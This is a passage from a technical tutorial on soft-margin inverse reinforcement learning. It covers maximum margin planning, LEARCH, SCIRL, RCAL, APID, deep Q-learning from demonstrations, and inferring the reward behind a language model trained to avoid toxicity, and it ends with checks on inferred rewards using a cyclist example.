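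The cyclist example uses λ = 1 and α = 0.1. At w = 0, the planner departs from the cyclist's choice at all five junctions to earn the bonus of 1 at each. It collects 0.81 of canal while she collects 3.24, so w rises to 0.243. After seven rounds, w is 1.27 and the bonus no longer makes up for losing a canal stretch. The planner now takes the canal path at every junction and collects 4.05, so the next round lowers w to 1.06. The weight then keeps moving between about 1.03 and 1.35, around the solution at 1.23.

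Ratliff and colleagues' convergence theorem describes this pattern. It assumes a constant step size α of at most 1/λ and subgradients of length at most G in a region around the solution. (The paper writes C for G, but this C is unrelated to the penalty weight.) The error bound then shrinks by a constant factor per round until w is within √(αG²/λ) of the solution. With step sizes that fall as 1/t, where t is the round number, w converges to the exact solution, but more slowly.

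The guarantee weakens as C grows. In the proof, the initial error's contribution to the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − αλ each round. With α = 0.1, it halves about every 7 rounds when C = 1 and about every 700 rounds when C = 100.

A* also requires every step to have a positive cost, where cost is negative reward. The learning algorithm can enforce this by moving w back to the nearest allowed values after each update. It can enforce prior knowledge in the same way, for example that one kind of terrain costs at least twice as much as another.

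The loss-augmented form is still used outside route planning. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses an "augmented suboptimality loss", which gives each alternative a bonus equal to a constant times its distance from the observed decision.

### What the slack bounds

Let ŷ be the route that the planner chooses under the learned reward once training is over and the bonus is gone. The slack is a maximum over all routes, so it is at least as large as the expression for ŷ:

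ξᵢ ≥ [w·fᵢ(ŷ) − w·fᵢ] + Lᵢ(ŷ).

The bracket is the suboptimality gap of the demonstrated route under the learned reward, and Lᵢ(ŷ) is the loss of the learned plan. The slack bounds their sum and, since neither can be negative, each of them separately. On the five-junction ride, the slack at w = 1.23 is 2. The cyclist's missed turning lowers her total by 1 under that reward, and the learned plan differs from her ride at one junction, which gives a loss of 1, so the bound on the sum is exact. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), unlike the bound from single actions, because the comparison already covers the whole route.

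The loss of 1 in this example arises because the learned plan takes the turning she missed. Maximum margin planning counts any departure from the record as an error, even an improvement. Ratliff and colleagues said they wanted to mimic behaviour and did not assume that a true reward lay behind it. Someone who wants to learn her preferences needs to look at the gap and the loss separately, which takes one more run of the planner.

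Their regret theorem also measures loss against the record. It covers a planner that meets n maps one at a time, proposes a route on each, then sees the correct route and updates w. Under the conditions of the formula for λ in the previous section (features of norm at most 1, and a reward w* with zero slack on every map), the total loss is at most

(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

With that λ, the bound becomes 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). (The paper omits the factor of 2 that results from substituting its λ into its first bound.) The average loss per map is therefore at most 0.47‖w*‖ after 100 maps and 0.064‖w*‖ after 10,000.

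*(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, by the same three researchers, drops the zero-slack condition and adds the total slack of w* to the bound. This total can grow in proportion to the number of maps. If the cyclist misses one of five turnings on every ride, w* = 1.23 has a slack of 2 each time, so the guarantee allows an average loss of 2 per ride however many rides she records. The learned plan that always takes the path has a loss of 1 on every ride, although that is how she wants to ride.

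The follow-up paper also considers planners that find only approximately optimal routes. If each subgradient is accurate to within a relative error η, the long-run bound on average loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η). The paper acknowledges that an approximate planner does not produce quite the kind of subgradient this result requires.

### Route planning on satellite and laser maps

Ratliff and colleagues tested the 2006 method on maps for outdoor robots. Each map was a grid of square cells, and a route could move from a cell to any of its eight neighbours. They divided each squared slack by a power of the route's length so that long demonstrations would not dominate.

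One experiment in "Maximum Margin Planning" took its features from a single satellite image, sorted into five colour classes and then smoothed to add information about nearby cells. The method learned one reward from a single demonstrated path that followed a road, and another from a single path that kept to the trees. On a separate part of the map, the first reward produced routes along the road and the second produced routes through the trees. The same features can therefore support opposite preferences, though the evidence is a few pictures of routes.

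The other experiment used laser readings from a helicopter, including elevation, reflectance and the local shape of the ground. On held-out terrain, the learned route often matched the demonstrated one. Where the two differed, the learned route still avoided buildings and grass in favour of roads.

The paper compares maximum margin planning with two other methods. The first is the next-step classifier whose errors accumulated along the path. In the second, a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost by hand, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The trainer had an advantage because they had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The regression's cost maps looked right, but its routes had a higher held-out loss than those of maximum margin planning. The classifier's loss was much higher than both.

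These results are good evidence for training through the planner. They are weaker evidence about slack, because the researchers did not vary the quality of the demonstrations or report how their "reasonable" penalty weight affected the routes.

### Nonlinear costs

A linear reward is limited by its features. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave the planner a grey satellite image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. No weighted sum of these separates roads from fields well, so the linear method produced nearly uniform costs and almost straight routes.

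They solved this by learning new features during training. After each run of the loss-augmented planner, they labelled cells on the planned route as needing a higher cost and cells on the demonstrated route as needing a lower one. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and its output became a new feature for every cell on every map. The first learned feature mostly detected roads. On held-out terrain, the resulting routes followed the human ones much more closely, and the method also beat the linear version with hand-designed features.

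They also trained a local driving system on 301 examples from an experienced operator. After a few rounds, it had a lower average loss than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The published curve averages over the examples, so it is weaker evidence than a held-out test. The demonstrations were also imperfect in an unusual way, because the operator stood outside the vehicle and could see things its sensors could not.

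*Learning to Search* replaced this method with a simpler one called LEARCH, which learns the logarithm of the cost. Costs therefore stay positive and can differ by large factors between kinds of terrain. With grey-image features, a version with a linear log-cost learned useful routes within six iterations, while linear maximum margin planning still found little more than the shortest path. The LEARCH update also removes the linear method's sensitivity to feature scaling. LEARCH has no explicit penalty on the size of the reward, so the number of training rounds limits complexity in place of C, and stopping early keeps the cost function simple. The paper reports hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over rough terrain with LEARCH.

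### Demonstrations that no cost can explain

Ratliff and colleagues report from that field work that slack can absorb small errors, but that many human demonstrations are bad enough to harm the learned costs elsewhere. People often draw routes a few per cent longer than necessary.

Suppose a demonstrated route crosses 105 cells of grass, the shortest route crosses 100, and every cell has the same features and cost c. The demonstrated route then costs 5c more than the shortest one. The only way to reduce this gap is to lower c, so every update pushes c towards zero. In one of their examples, training on a path that stayed very far from some obstacles lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner could no longer reproduce a second, sensible demonstration.

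To fix this, they divide each route's visit counts by their overall size before comparing routes. The counts for two routes over identical terrain then cancel, even if one route is longer. Where the terrain differs, the normalised update still points in a direction that reduces the original objective. In the same example, normalising kept the cost of grass high enough for the planner to reproduce the sensible route.

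Other demonstrations make sense alone but conflict with one another, for instance when someone passes too close to an obstacle on one route and keeps clear of it on the next. For these, the researchers replace the demonstrated route with the lowest-cost route inside a narrow corridor around it, so that small wobbles don't affect the learned costs. The objective is no longer convex, because the lowest-cost route in the corridor depends on the costs being learned. The researchers still found the solutions satisfactory with more than a few examples. They recommend choosing the corridor's width by performance on validation routes, since a corridor that is too wide also smooths away detours that the demonstrator intended.

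## Working without a model of the environment

A recorded ride gives an estimate of the discounted feature totals for the turns the cyclist took, but not for the ones she passed up. The programs described so far compute the missing totals from transition probabilities or a map. Without these, a researcher has to estimate the missing totals from other data or make an assumption about them.

### A classifier whose weights are a reward

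Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, build on the similarity between the soft-margin program and an ordinary classifier. A linear classifier scores each label for an input and picks the label with the highest score. Here the input is a state s, the label is an action a, and each pair is described by μ(s,a), the demonstrator's expected discounted feature totals after she takes action a in state s and then follows her own policy. The score w·μ(s,a) is then the action value Q(s,a), so the weights that best predict her actions also serve as reward weights.

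The algorithm, SCIRL, first estimates μ for every action in each recorded state, then trains the classifier. Klein and colleagues train it with the soft-margin program, giving each decision its own slack, averaging the slacks, and using the estimates in place of exact totals. SCIRL never has to find an optimal policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning must find one in every round.

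The estimates of μ can come from several kinds of data:

| Method | What it needs | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | A simulator, and the demonstrator's policy to continue from any state | Sampling noise, which halves when the number of rollouts quadruples |
| Temporal differences | Recorded transitions that include other actions | Sampling noise, and whatever the chosen functions cannot represent |
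| Delay heuristic | The demonstrator's own trajectories | A systematic error for every action she did not take |

Rollouts estimate μ(s,a) by taking each action in a simulator and then following the demonstrator's policy until the run ends. Ten rollouts for each of five actions in 400 recorded states would take 20,000 runs. Temporal-difference methods start from the equation that μ(s,a) equals φ(s) plus γ times the expected total from the next state, and fit a function that satisfies it as closely as possible on the recorded transitions.

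The delay heuristic can be used when only the demonstrations are available. It assumes that any other action just delays the demonstrated action a* by one step, in which no feature occurs, so μ(s,a) = γμ(s,a*). The feature difference is then (1 − γ)μ(s,a*) for every alternative. If the features describe only states, the program doesn't use the identity of the demonstrated action and just rewards the features that the demonstrator went on to encounter.

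The heuristic can reverse a preference. Suppose a cyclist who hates hills takes a turning with one climbing stretch to avoid a turning with three. With γ = 0.9 and the climb starting one step ahead, the true feature difference is 0.9 − 2.44 = −1.54, so the weight on climbing should be negative. But the heuristic gives the avoided turning a total of 0.81, which makes the difference 0.09 and the weight positive.

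More generally, the optimal weights are a sum of feature differences with non-negative multipliers. If no feature is ever negative, the heuristic makes all these differences non-negative, so it can never infer that the demonstrator dislikes something. Slack also stops indicating mistakes, because a large enough reward on everything she encountered satisfies every constraint. For example, if she missed a turn and ended up on the market street, the market street gets a positive weight.

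Short recordings add another error because the totals stop where the recording stops. For a feature present at every step, with γ = 0.9, the first total misses 73% of the discounted future in a three-step recording and 12% in a twenty-step recording.

### What the guarantee covers

Klein and colleagues bound the demonstrator's average suboptimality gap under the inferred reward, over the states she visits:

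gap ≤ K/(1 − γ) × [ε_Q + 2γR_max ε_c/(1 − γ)].

Here ε_c is the share of her decisions that the classifier gets wrong, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. ε_Q measures how unevenly the estimation errors are spread across actions. Within each state, it is the largest error in estimated action value minus the smallest, and this difference is averaged over states. An error that raises the estimated values of all actions equally does no harm, because the classifier only compares those values.

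The factor K, which is at least 1, measures how much more often other policies could visit a state than the demonstrator does. If another policy can reach a state that the demonstrator never enters, K is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens, for example, when the demonstrator is a driver who never leaves the road but another policy could.

Even in the best case, with K = 1 and perfect estimates of μ, the bound is small only if the classifier rarely errs. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound equals 180ε_c, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires a classifier that errs on fewer than 0.56% of decisions. At an error rate of about 11%, the bound reaches 20, the largest gap possible.

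The demonstrator's mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If she errs in 5% of the states she visits and the classifier correctly chooses a different action in those states, ε_c is at least 5% and the bound is at least 9. The theorem measures how well the reward explains all of her behaviour, including mistakes that a good reward should not explain.

The zero reward also satisfies the bound, since no policy has a gap under it. Klein and colleagues argue that the classifier is very unlikely to return this reward, because it would then predict actions no better than chance. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is consistent, but if she varies her choices and no action has a majority, a program with one slack per decision can return equal values.

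One test of SCIRL with the delay heuristic used a simulated three-lane highway. The demonstrator drove optimally for a reward that favoured speed, penalised leaving the road and penalised collisions more. The learner received between 9 and 400 steps of driving, described by 729 combinations of positions and speeds. After about 100 steps, the best policy for SCIRL's reward did as well as Abbeel and Ng's method, which had the full model, and both came close to the demonstrator. A plain classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. SCIRL also ran roughly a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of Abbeel and Ng's method.

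So the heuristic can work well despite its crude assumption, at least when the demonstrator is competent and mostly visits good states. The experiment did not include a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

### Whether the reward is worth estimating

A plain classifier copies the demonstrator's actions and needs no reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared copying with estimating a reward and found that theory favours copying. A copied policy loses at most 2R_max ε_c/(1 − γ)² in value over the states the demonstrator visits, with no factor K and no ε_Q. They conclude that estimating a reward only adds errors. However, neither this bound nor SCIRL's is a tighter version of the other, because this one limits the copied policy's loss under the true reward and SCIRL's limits the demonstrator's loss under the inferred reward.

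Their experimental results were more mixed. They generated 100 random decision processes with 50 to 100 states each and trained on a single optimal trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the plain classifier did better as the data grew. SCIRL did better when only a few pairs had a reward or when the reward depended on the state alone. Their explanation is that frequent, informative rewards make the distant future matter less, so copying the immediate choice is enough.

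The clearest advantage of inferring a reward appeared when the transition probabilities changed but the possible next states stayed the same. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, planning again with the inferred reward beat a perfect copy of the demonstrator's old policy, so no method that only copies actions could have done as well.

In these tests the planner knew the transitions exactly, although SCIRL had not needed them to infer the reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, instead passed SCIRL's reward to least-squares policy iteration, which estimates action values from recorded transitions. On the highway, this algorithm failed to converge when it had only the demonstrator's driving. After they added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each, it found a good policy. A researcher can thus infer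 a reward from demonstrations alone and still need more data to find a good policy for it.

### Adding transitions to the classifier

The 2014 paper proposes its own method, RCAL, which learns a score q(s,a) for each action directly. It uses the same large-margin loss as SCIRL's classifier, but the scores need not come from a weighted sum of reward features. Any set of scores implies a reward, namely q(s,a) minus γ times the expected best score in the next state. If the demonstrated actions have the highest scores, they are optimal for that reward. RCAL adds a penalty on its size,

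λ × the average of |q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′)|,

over all the recorded transitions, whoever made them. Like Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute rewards, it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so each term of RCAL's penalty uses the next state that was recorded instead of an average over the possible next states. When the environment is random, this makes RCAL penalise unpredictability as if it were reward. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states with best scores of 0 and 2. With γ = 0.9 and q(s,a) = 0.9, the implied reward is zero, but the recorded transitions give 0.9 and −0.9, so the average penalty, which uses absolute values, is 0.9.

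The penalty also assumes that future actions are optimal, which makes the objective non-convex. RCAL represents q as a sum of small decision trees, so the researcher does not have to choose features.

Piot and colleagues found that on the highway task, with demonstrator data alone, RCAL beat the same classifier without the penalty. After they added data from random driving, RCAL matched SCIRL's final performance with fewer demonstrations, using 30 trees where SCIRL used 3,645 features. On random decision processes with sparse rewards, it performed best of all the methods tested. RCAL outputs a policy, and its penalty suits only tasks with rare rewards. The demonstrators in these tests were again optimal.

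### Advice alongside a known reward

*Learning from Limited Demonstrations* (Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, 2013) uses slack variables for a problem other than inverse reinforcement learning. The learner receives rewards from the environment as it acts and uses the demonstrations only as advice. The method, approximate policy iteration with demonstration (APID), therefore learns a policy without inferring a reward.

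Policy iteration alternates between estimating the action values of the current policy π and switching to the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state. APID changes the estimation step. It chooses the function Q that minimises

‖Q − T^πQ‖² + λJ²(Q) + (α/m) Σ ξᵢ

subject to Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ≥ Q(sᵢ,a) + 1 − ξᵢ for each of the m demonstrated decisions and every alternative a, with ξᵢ ≥ 0. T^πQ(s,a) is the observed reward plus the discounted value, according to Q, of following π from the next state. The first term is thus the average squared inconsistency between Q and the rewards, and J measures how complicated Q is. α plays the role of the penalty weight C. At α = 0 the method ignores the demonstrations, and as α grows it turns into a classifier that ignores the rewards.

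Sampled transitions cause the same kind of error here as in RCAL. In the example with next-state values of 0 and 2, the correct Q has zero inconsistency, but squaring each sampled difference gives 0.81. Kim and colleagues avoid this bias by fitting a function to the sampled targets, which averages out the noise, and then comparing Q with that function. The remaining error depends on how well the fitted function can represent the true targets.

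The margin of 1 also means something different. In reward inference it only sets the scale, but here the observed rewards have already set it. Suppose a turning ends the cyclist's ride, so that its value is just the reward observed for it. She takes a turning worth 5.0 when the other is worth 5.1. In a simplified version of the program, the two values minimise

(Q₁ − 5.0)² + (Q₂ − 5.1)² + p max(0, 1 − Q₁ + Q₂),

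where p is the price of slack. The solution for p below 1.1 raises Q₁ and lowers Q₂ by p/2 each, so her turning leads by p − 0.1. The learner follows her advice if p is above 0.1 and overrules it otherwise. If her choice had cost her 3 instead of 0.1, the learner would overrule it for any p below 3.

When the reward is observed, the program can reduce the influence of a serious mistake, which would affect the weights most if the reward had to be inferred.

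Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the inconsistency of Q at each round. The bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) in the number of observations n when there is plenty of trial-and-error data and α is close to zero. It is not useful when demonstrations outnumber observations.

One test of APID used a simulated car that has to reach and hold a target speed. With 15 optimal demonstrations, APID did better on average than least-squares policy iteration and varied much less between runs. Copying the demonstrations did worst. Another test used 100 demonstrations from a demonstrator that chose actions at random half the time. APID and policy iteration both overcame the bad demonstrations, but copying did not.

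They also compared APID with DAgger, an imitation method that repeatedly collects more advice from the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random a quarter of the time, DAgger's performance deteriorated badly while APID's improved. With an optimal demonstrator and plenty of advice, the two methods performed about equally well.

These results show that slack can protect a learner from bad demonstrations, but the experimenters used their knowledge of the demonstrator's quality to set α/m, which controls how much the learner relies on the demonstrations. They set it to 1 when the demonstrator was optimal and to 0.01 when it was not. In practice, someone would have to choose α by validation, which is easier here than in reward inference because the learner can measure its own return.

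The researchers also gave APID a harder test, in which a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal around boxes and a couch after one demonstration. After about 18 minutes of training, APID reached the goal in 36.1 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. Neither policy iteration nor copying the demonstration reached the goal. The researchers started α/m at 0.9 and lowered it as the robot gathered its own experience.

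### The same loss in deep Q-learning

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, brought the idea to neural networks. Two of the researchers behind RCAL, Piot and Pietquin, were among them. Q-learning trains a network to predict action values from observed rewards, and the new method adds, for each demonstrated decision,

maxₐ [Q(s,a) + l(a)] − Q(s,a*),

where l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for the others. This is the least slack that the decision needs with a margin of 0.8.

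The margin loss mainly deals with actions that nobody demonstrated. Q-learning estimates the value of each step using the highest-valued action in the next state. If most actions never appear in the data, the network's estimates for them are arbitrary, and the highest estimate spreads to earlier states. The margin loss pushes these estimates below the value of the demonstrated action. Like the delay heuristic, it treats untried actions as worse, but here later experience can correct that assumption.

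Hester and colleagues recorded a person playing 42 Atari games, between three and twelve times each. Over the first million steps, their method outscored the same learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and it eventually beat the best demonstration in 14. Pure imitation did not match the demonstrator in any game. In the two games where they removed the margin loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

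The reward comes from the game, so this method does not infer preferences either. It also applies the margin loss to the demonstrations throughout training, which favours the person's moves even where the learner has found better ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used the same loss to train a team of five simulated drones.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model

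With language models, the lack of a transition model hardly matters when the reward scores one complete answer to one prompt. Nothing follows the answer, so the feature difference is the features of one answer minus those of another. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover the reward that shaped a trained model.

They trained small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. For each of 20,000 pairs per model family, they took one answer from the original model and one from the trained model, and labelled the trained model's answer as preferred. The trained model is thus the demonstrator. Their max-margin baseline minimises the average of

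max(0, M − [R(preferred) − R(other)]),

with M = 0.8. The program has no explicit slack variables, but this hinge loss equals the slack that each pair needs.

Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning finds pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. It trains a second part of the reward on these "failures", with a larger margin and an extra weight that starts at 10 and decays. A soft margin lets such pairs fall short of the margin because they may be mistakes, but failure-aware training treats them as the most informative pairs and increases the penalty for ranking them wrongly.

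Patel and colleagues prove that larger margins on failures shrink the feasible reward set, and argue that this makes the reward less ambiguous. But for linear rewards with a positive margin on every pair, the larger margins restrict only the reward's scale, because any reward that meets the ordinary margins also meets the larger ones when multiplied by a large enough constant. The theorem therefore does not rule out any ranking of the answers, and support for the method has to come from its experiments.

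They compared max-margin and maximum-entropy baselines with failure-aware versions of each. One version finds failures from small reward differences, and another uses the true toxicity labels. On held-out answers for the 410-million-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
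| Max-margin, failures from small differences | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures from small differences | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

F1 and AUC measure how well the reward sorts good answers from bad ones, and higher is better. The distance compares the inferred and true rewards after removing differences of scale and offset. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

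Finding failures from small differences improved the sorting but moved the learned reward further from the true reward. The paper's discussion reports the lowest distance for this version, which contradicts the paper's figures. Only the versions given the true labels came closer to the true reward than their baselines, and someone auditing a model with unknown training goals would not have those labels.

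The inferred rewards were still useful for training. Patel and colleagues retrained an original model with each reward, and it produced toxic text about 6% of the time with the failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard inferred reward and 4% with the true reward. On 10,000 held-out online comments, the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001 that the maximum-entropy baseline got wrong, and the reverse was true for 457, so the failure-aware reward's accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher.

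The failure-aware method lost its advantage over the baselines, and sometimes did slightly worse, when few of the pairs set a toxic answer against a harmless one. If both answers are harmless, the trained model's answer still counts as preferred, although toxicity gives no reason to prefer it. The reward then differs little between the two, so the method is likely to flag the pair as a failure and give it extra weight. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that small reward differences can reflect a real lack of preference, which their method may wrongly treat as an error.

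## Checking the inferred reward

Cross-validation measures how well a reward predicts the demonstrator's decisions, and the largest slack bounds how much value she gave up according to that reward. A reward can do well on both and still misdescribe what she wants. Further checks can look for such errors, starting with those that need only the fitted weights and ending with those that need new behaviour.

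### Near-zero weights

A total slack close to the number of comparisons indicates failure, because a reward of zero has a slack of 1 on each comparison. Small weights alone are weak evidence of failure, since they may only reflect a small slack penalty C.

Weights near zero can mean that C is too small or that the recorded choices cancel out, as they do for the cyclist who takes one turning and misses the other. Multiplying C by ten and refitting distinguishes the two, because the weights grow only if C was too small.

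The first remedy is to add slack, as Gammelli and colleagues recommend, along with a scaled margin for whole routes. If the program already has both, the researcher can split the record by purpose, such as commuting and shopping, or look for a missing feature.

A feature may get zero weight because the demonstrator doesn't care about it or because it never differed between her options. The optimal weights are a sum of feature differences, so a feature that never differs gets a weight of exactly zero. Only demonstrations in which the feature differs between options can then show whether she cares about it.

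### Where the slack falls

Two cyclists each choose between two roads 60 times, ten times in each combination of junction and weather. These invented tables show the slack in each combination.

First cyclist:

| Junction | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Hill | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Traffic lights | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Second cyclist:

| Junction | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 0.3 | 9.4 |
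| Hill | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic lights | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both cyclists have a total slack of 12. The first cyclist's slack is spread evenly, which suggests occasional lapses, and a soft margin handles those reasonably well. The second cyclist's slack is almost all at the canal path in wet weather, which is a sign that the inferred reward fails there.

Suppose six of her choices there have a slack above 1. If six slips fell at random among 60 decisions, the chance of all six being in the same cell would be about 1 in 40,000. This assumes the decisions are independent, so six choices from one wet evening would be much weaker evidence than six from different evenings.

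There are several possible causes, and they need different remedies:

- **A missing feature.** She may dislike mud, which the reward leaves out. The remedy is to add it.
- **A wrong transition model.** The map may show the path as open when it floods. Comparing predicted with recorded journeys tests this without using the reward at all.
- **A wrong list of options.** A locked gate may have left her no choice, so the comparison should go. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which errors of this kind were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.
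- **A recurring bias.** Her hood may hide the turning whenever it rains. The researcher needs decisions in which the bias cannot operate, such as rides with a navigation device that announces the turning.

Adding a feature for "canal path in the wet" would remove the slack whatever its cause. A better test is to add a general feature for mud and check whether it also predicts her choices on other unpaved tracks.

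Slack can also appear at a step where the demonstrator chose well. When the program evaluates actions using the demonstrator's own later behaviour, a poor later choice can make a sensible earlier one look bad. Recomputing the earlier slack with the later choice corrected shows whether the later choice caused it.

A large C can also hide a mistake, because the program fits the reward to it. At C = 8 in the five-decision example, the missed turning has no slack when the program trains on it, but a slack of 2 when the program trains on only the other four decisions. Mapping the slack on held-out rides avoids this problem.

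Real flight data provide an example of deviations concentrated in one variable. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 3,325 landing approaches between Lhasa and Chengdu and found that vertical speed was the main source of departures from standard procedure. They used a maximum-entropy method, which has no slack variables, and described each second of flight by its descent rate, turning and acceleration.

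This may reflect how pilots fly, but part of it may come from the model that identified the states. For one common kind of fast descent, that model agreed with the rule-based label only 16% of the time. The inferred reward gave steady descent a weight of 0.69, compared with 1.12 each for steady heading and steady speed. The lower weight could mean either that pilots value a steady descent less or that they find it harder to maintain.

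### Refitting with different data and settings

Removing one ride at a time shows whether a preference depends on a single record. At C = 4, the five-decision example gives w = (1, 2), so a kilometre of market street is worth two of canal. Removing any one of the correct choices leaves these weights unchanged, but removing the missed turning changes them to (1, 0), which makes the market street worth nothing.

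A reversal like this means that the record is not enough to determine the preference. The researcher can either collect more decisions involving the market street or report its weight as unknown. With summed slack, removing a ride whose comparisons all exceed the margin can't change the solution, so the researcher only needs to refit with each of the other rides removed in turn. If the rider repeats a mistake every evening, the researcher can remove a whole junction at a time, as with validation folds.

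Another check is to refit the reward with a different definition of skill. Chen and colleagues trained on the 20% of flights that spent the most time in the standard state, with steady descent, heading and speed. This made a high reward for that state almost inevitable, so they repeated the fit with a selection rule that did not refer to standard procedure. The two rewards were highly correlated.

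That result is reassuring, but the groups were already similar. The selected flights spent 95.4% of their time in the standard state, compared with 92.6% for the rest. Chen and colleagues also removed the feature that marked the standard state, and the ranking of the states by reward stayed the same.

If the preferences change with the selection rule, one remedy is to judge skill by something outside the reward's features, such as an instructor's rating. If groups chosen this way still disagree, they may want different things and need separate rewards.

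Finally, the researcher refits the reward with C halved and again with C doubled. In the five-decision example, the planner's preference switches from the canal to the market street at C = 2. If C starts at 1/3, neither change switches the preference, but if C starts at 1.5, doubling it does. If a preference switches, the researcher should rely only on choices that stay the same across the plausible range of C.

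In all these refits, comparing the choices each reward produces on a fixed set of planning problems is better than comparing the weights, because two sets of weights can look different and still lead to the same choices.

### Planning in a changed environment

A cyclist comes to a junction where the path leads to a bridge and the road leads to a square. From either place, she rides straight home. She takes the path. Let γ = 0.5, and give every action its own reward. Three possible rewards are:

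| Reward | Take the path | Take the road | Ride on from the bridge | Ride on from the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| C′ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Under all three rewards, the path beats the road by exactly 1. For example, under reward B the road is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0 and the path is worth 1. All three rewards therefore have zero slack, and more rides on the same streets would not help distinguish them.

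Now roadworks divert the road to the bridge. The path still scores higher than the road by 1 under reward A and by 0.8 under reward C′, but the road scores higher by 3 under reward B. A planner using reward B would send her down the road to collect the 4, because she no longer passes through the square, where the −8 used to cancel it.

Behaviour that the demonstrator would reject is a sign that the inferred reward is wrong. The remedy is to record her choices in the changed environment and fit them together with the original demonstrations. If she still takes the path during the roadworks, reward B needs a slack of 4 there, while reward A needs none. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning (2022)* describes earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity of the reward.

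This check matters more when the reward is used to understand someone, because it must then match her real intentions. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used only to imitate her need not match them, as long as it helps the imitation.

Planned behaviour can also be unacceptable even when it matches the demonstrator's wishes. If she likes to cut across a playground, an accurate reward will favour doing so. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists this among the limitations of the soft-margin program. Fitting her preferences more closely would not prevent this behaviour, so the planner needs a separate rule against crossing the playground.

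### Why a good fit does not single out a reward

Rewards A, B and C′ differ by potential-based shaping. To shape a reward, choose any number ψ(s) for each state, with zero at the end of the journey, and add

γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ψ(s′) − ψ(s)

to the reward for each action a in state s. Along any route, the discounted ψ of each later state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only −ψ(s) from the first state remains. The value of every action in that state changes by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same.

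Setting ψ to 8 at the square and 0 elsewhere turns reward A into reward B. Setting it to 0.5 at the junction, −0.2 at the bridge and 0.2 at the square gives reward C′. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. Shaping also preserves every slack, and therefore the held-out hinge loss in the same environment.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that describes the whole feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator. With discounting, it is

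r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a),

where A(s,a) is the lead of the demonstrated action over a. It is zero for the demonstrated action and at least zero for the others. If every state-action pair has its own reward, V can be any set of numbers. For a grid of 256 states with four actions in each, that leaves 256 values completely free and 768 leads that only have to be non-negative.

The soft margin changes the lower limit on each lead from 0 to 1 − ξ, but it does not restrict V. The term ½‖w‖² then determines which reward is chosen. In the cyclist's example, this is reward C′ whenever the penalty weight is at least 0.4, because no other reward with a lead of 1 has a smaller sum of squares. Reward C′ is chosen for its small numbers, and nothing in her behaviour supports it over reward A.

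Probability models have the same difficulty. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators whose choices follow an entropy-regularised model, which makes better actions more likely. It proves that their behaviour in one environment does not determine shaping or the rewards of state-action pairs they never reach.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the extreme case where nothing normalises the reward, so using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as the reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. If a cyclist takes the path on 90% of evenings and the road on the rest, the path gets a reward of −0.11 and the road gets −2.30. These rewards reproduce her habits but contain no information about where either route leads.

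Limiting the features reduces the ambiguity, because a reward built from canal and climbing distances cannot express most shaped versions of itself. The inferred reward then depends partly on the assumption that these features are enough.

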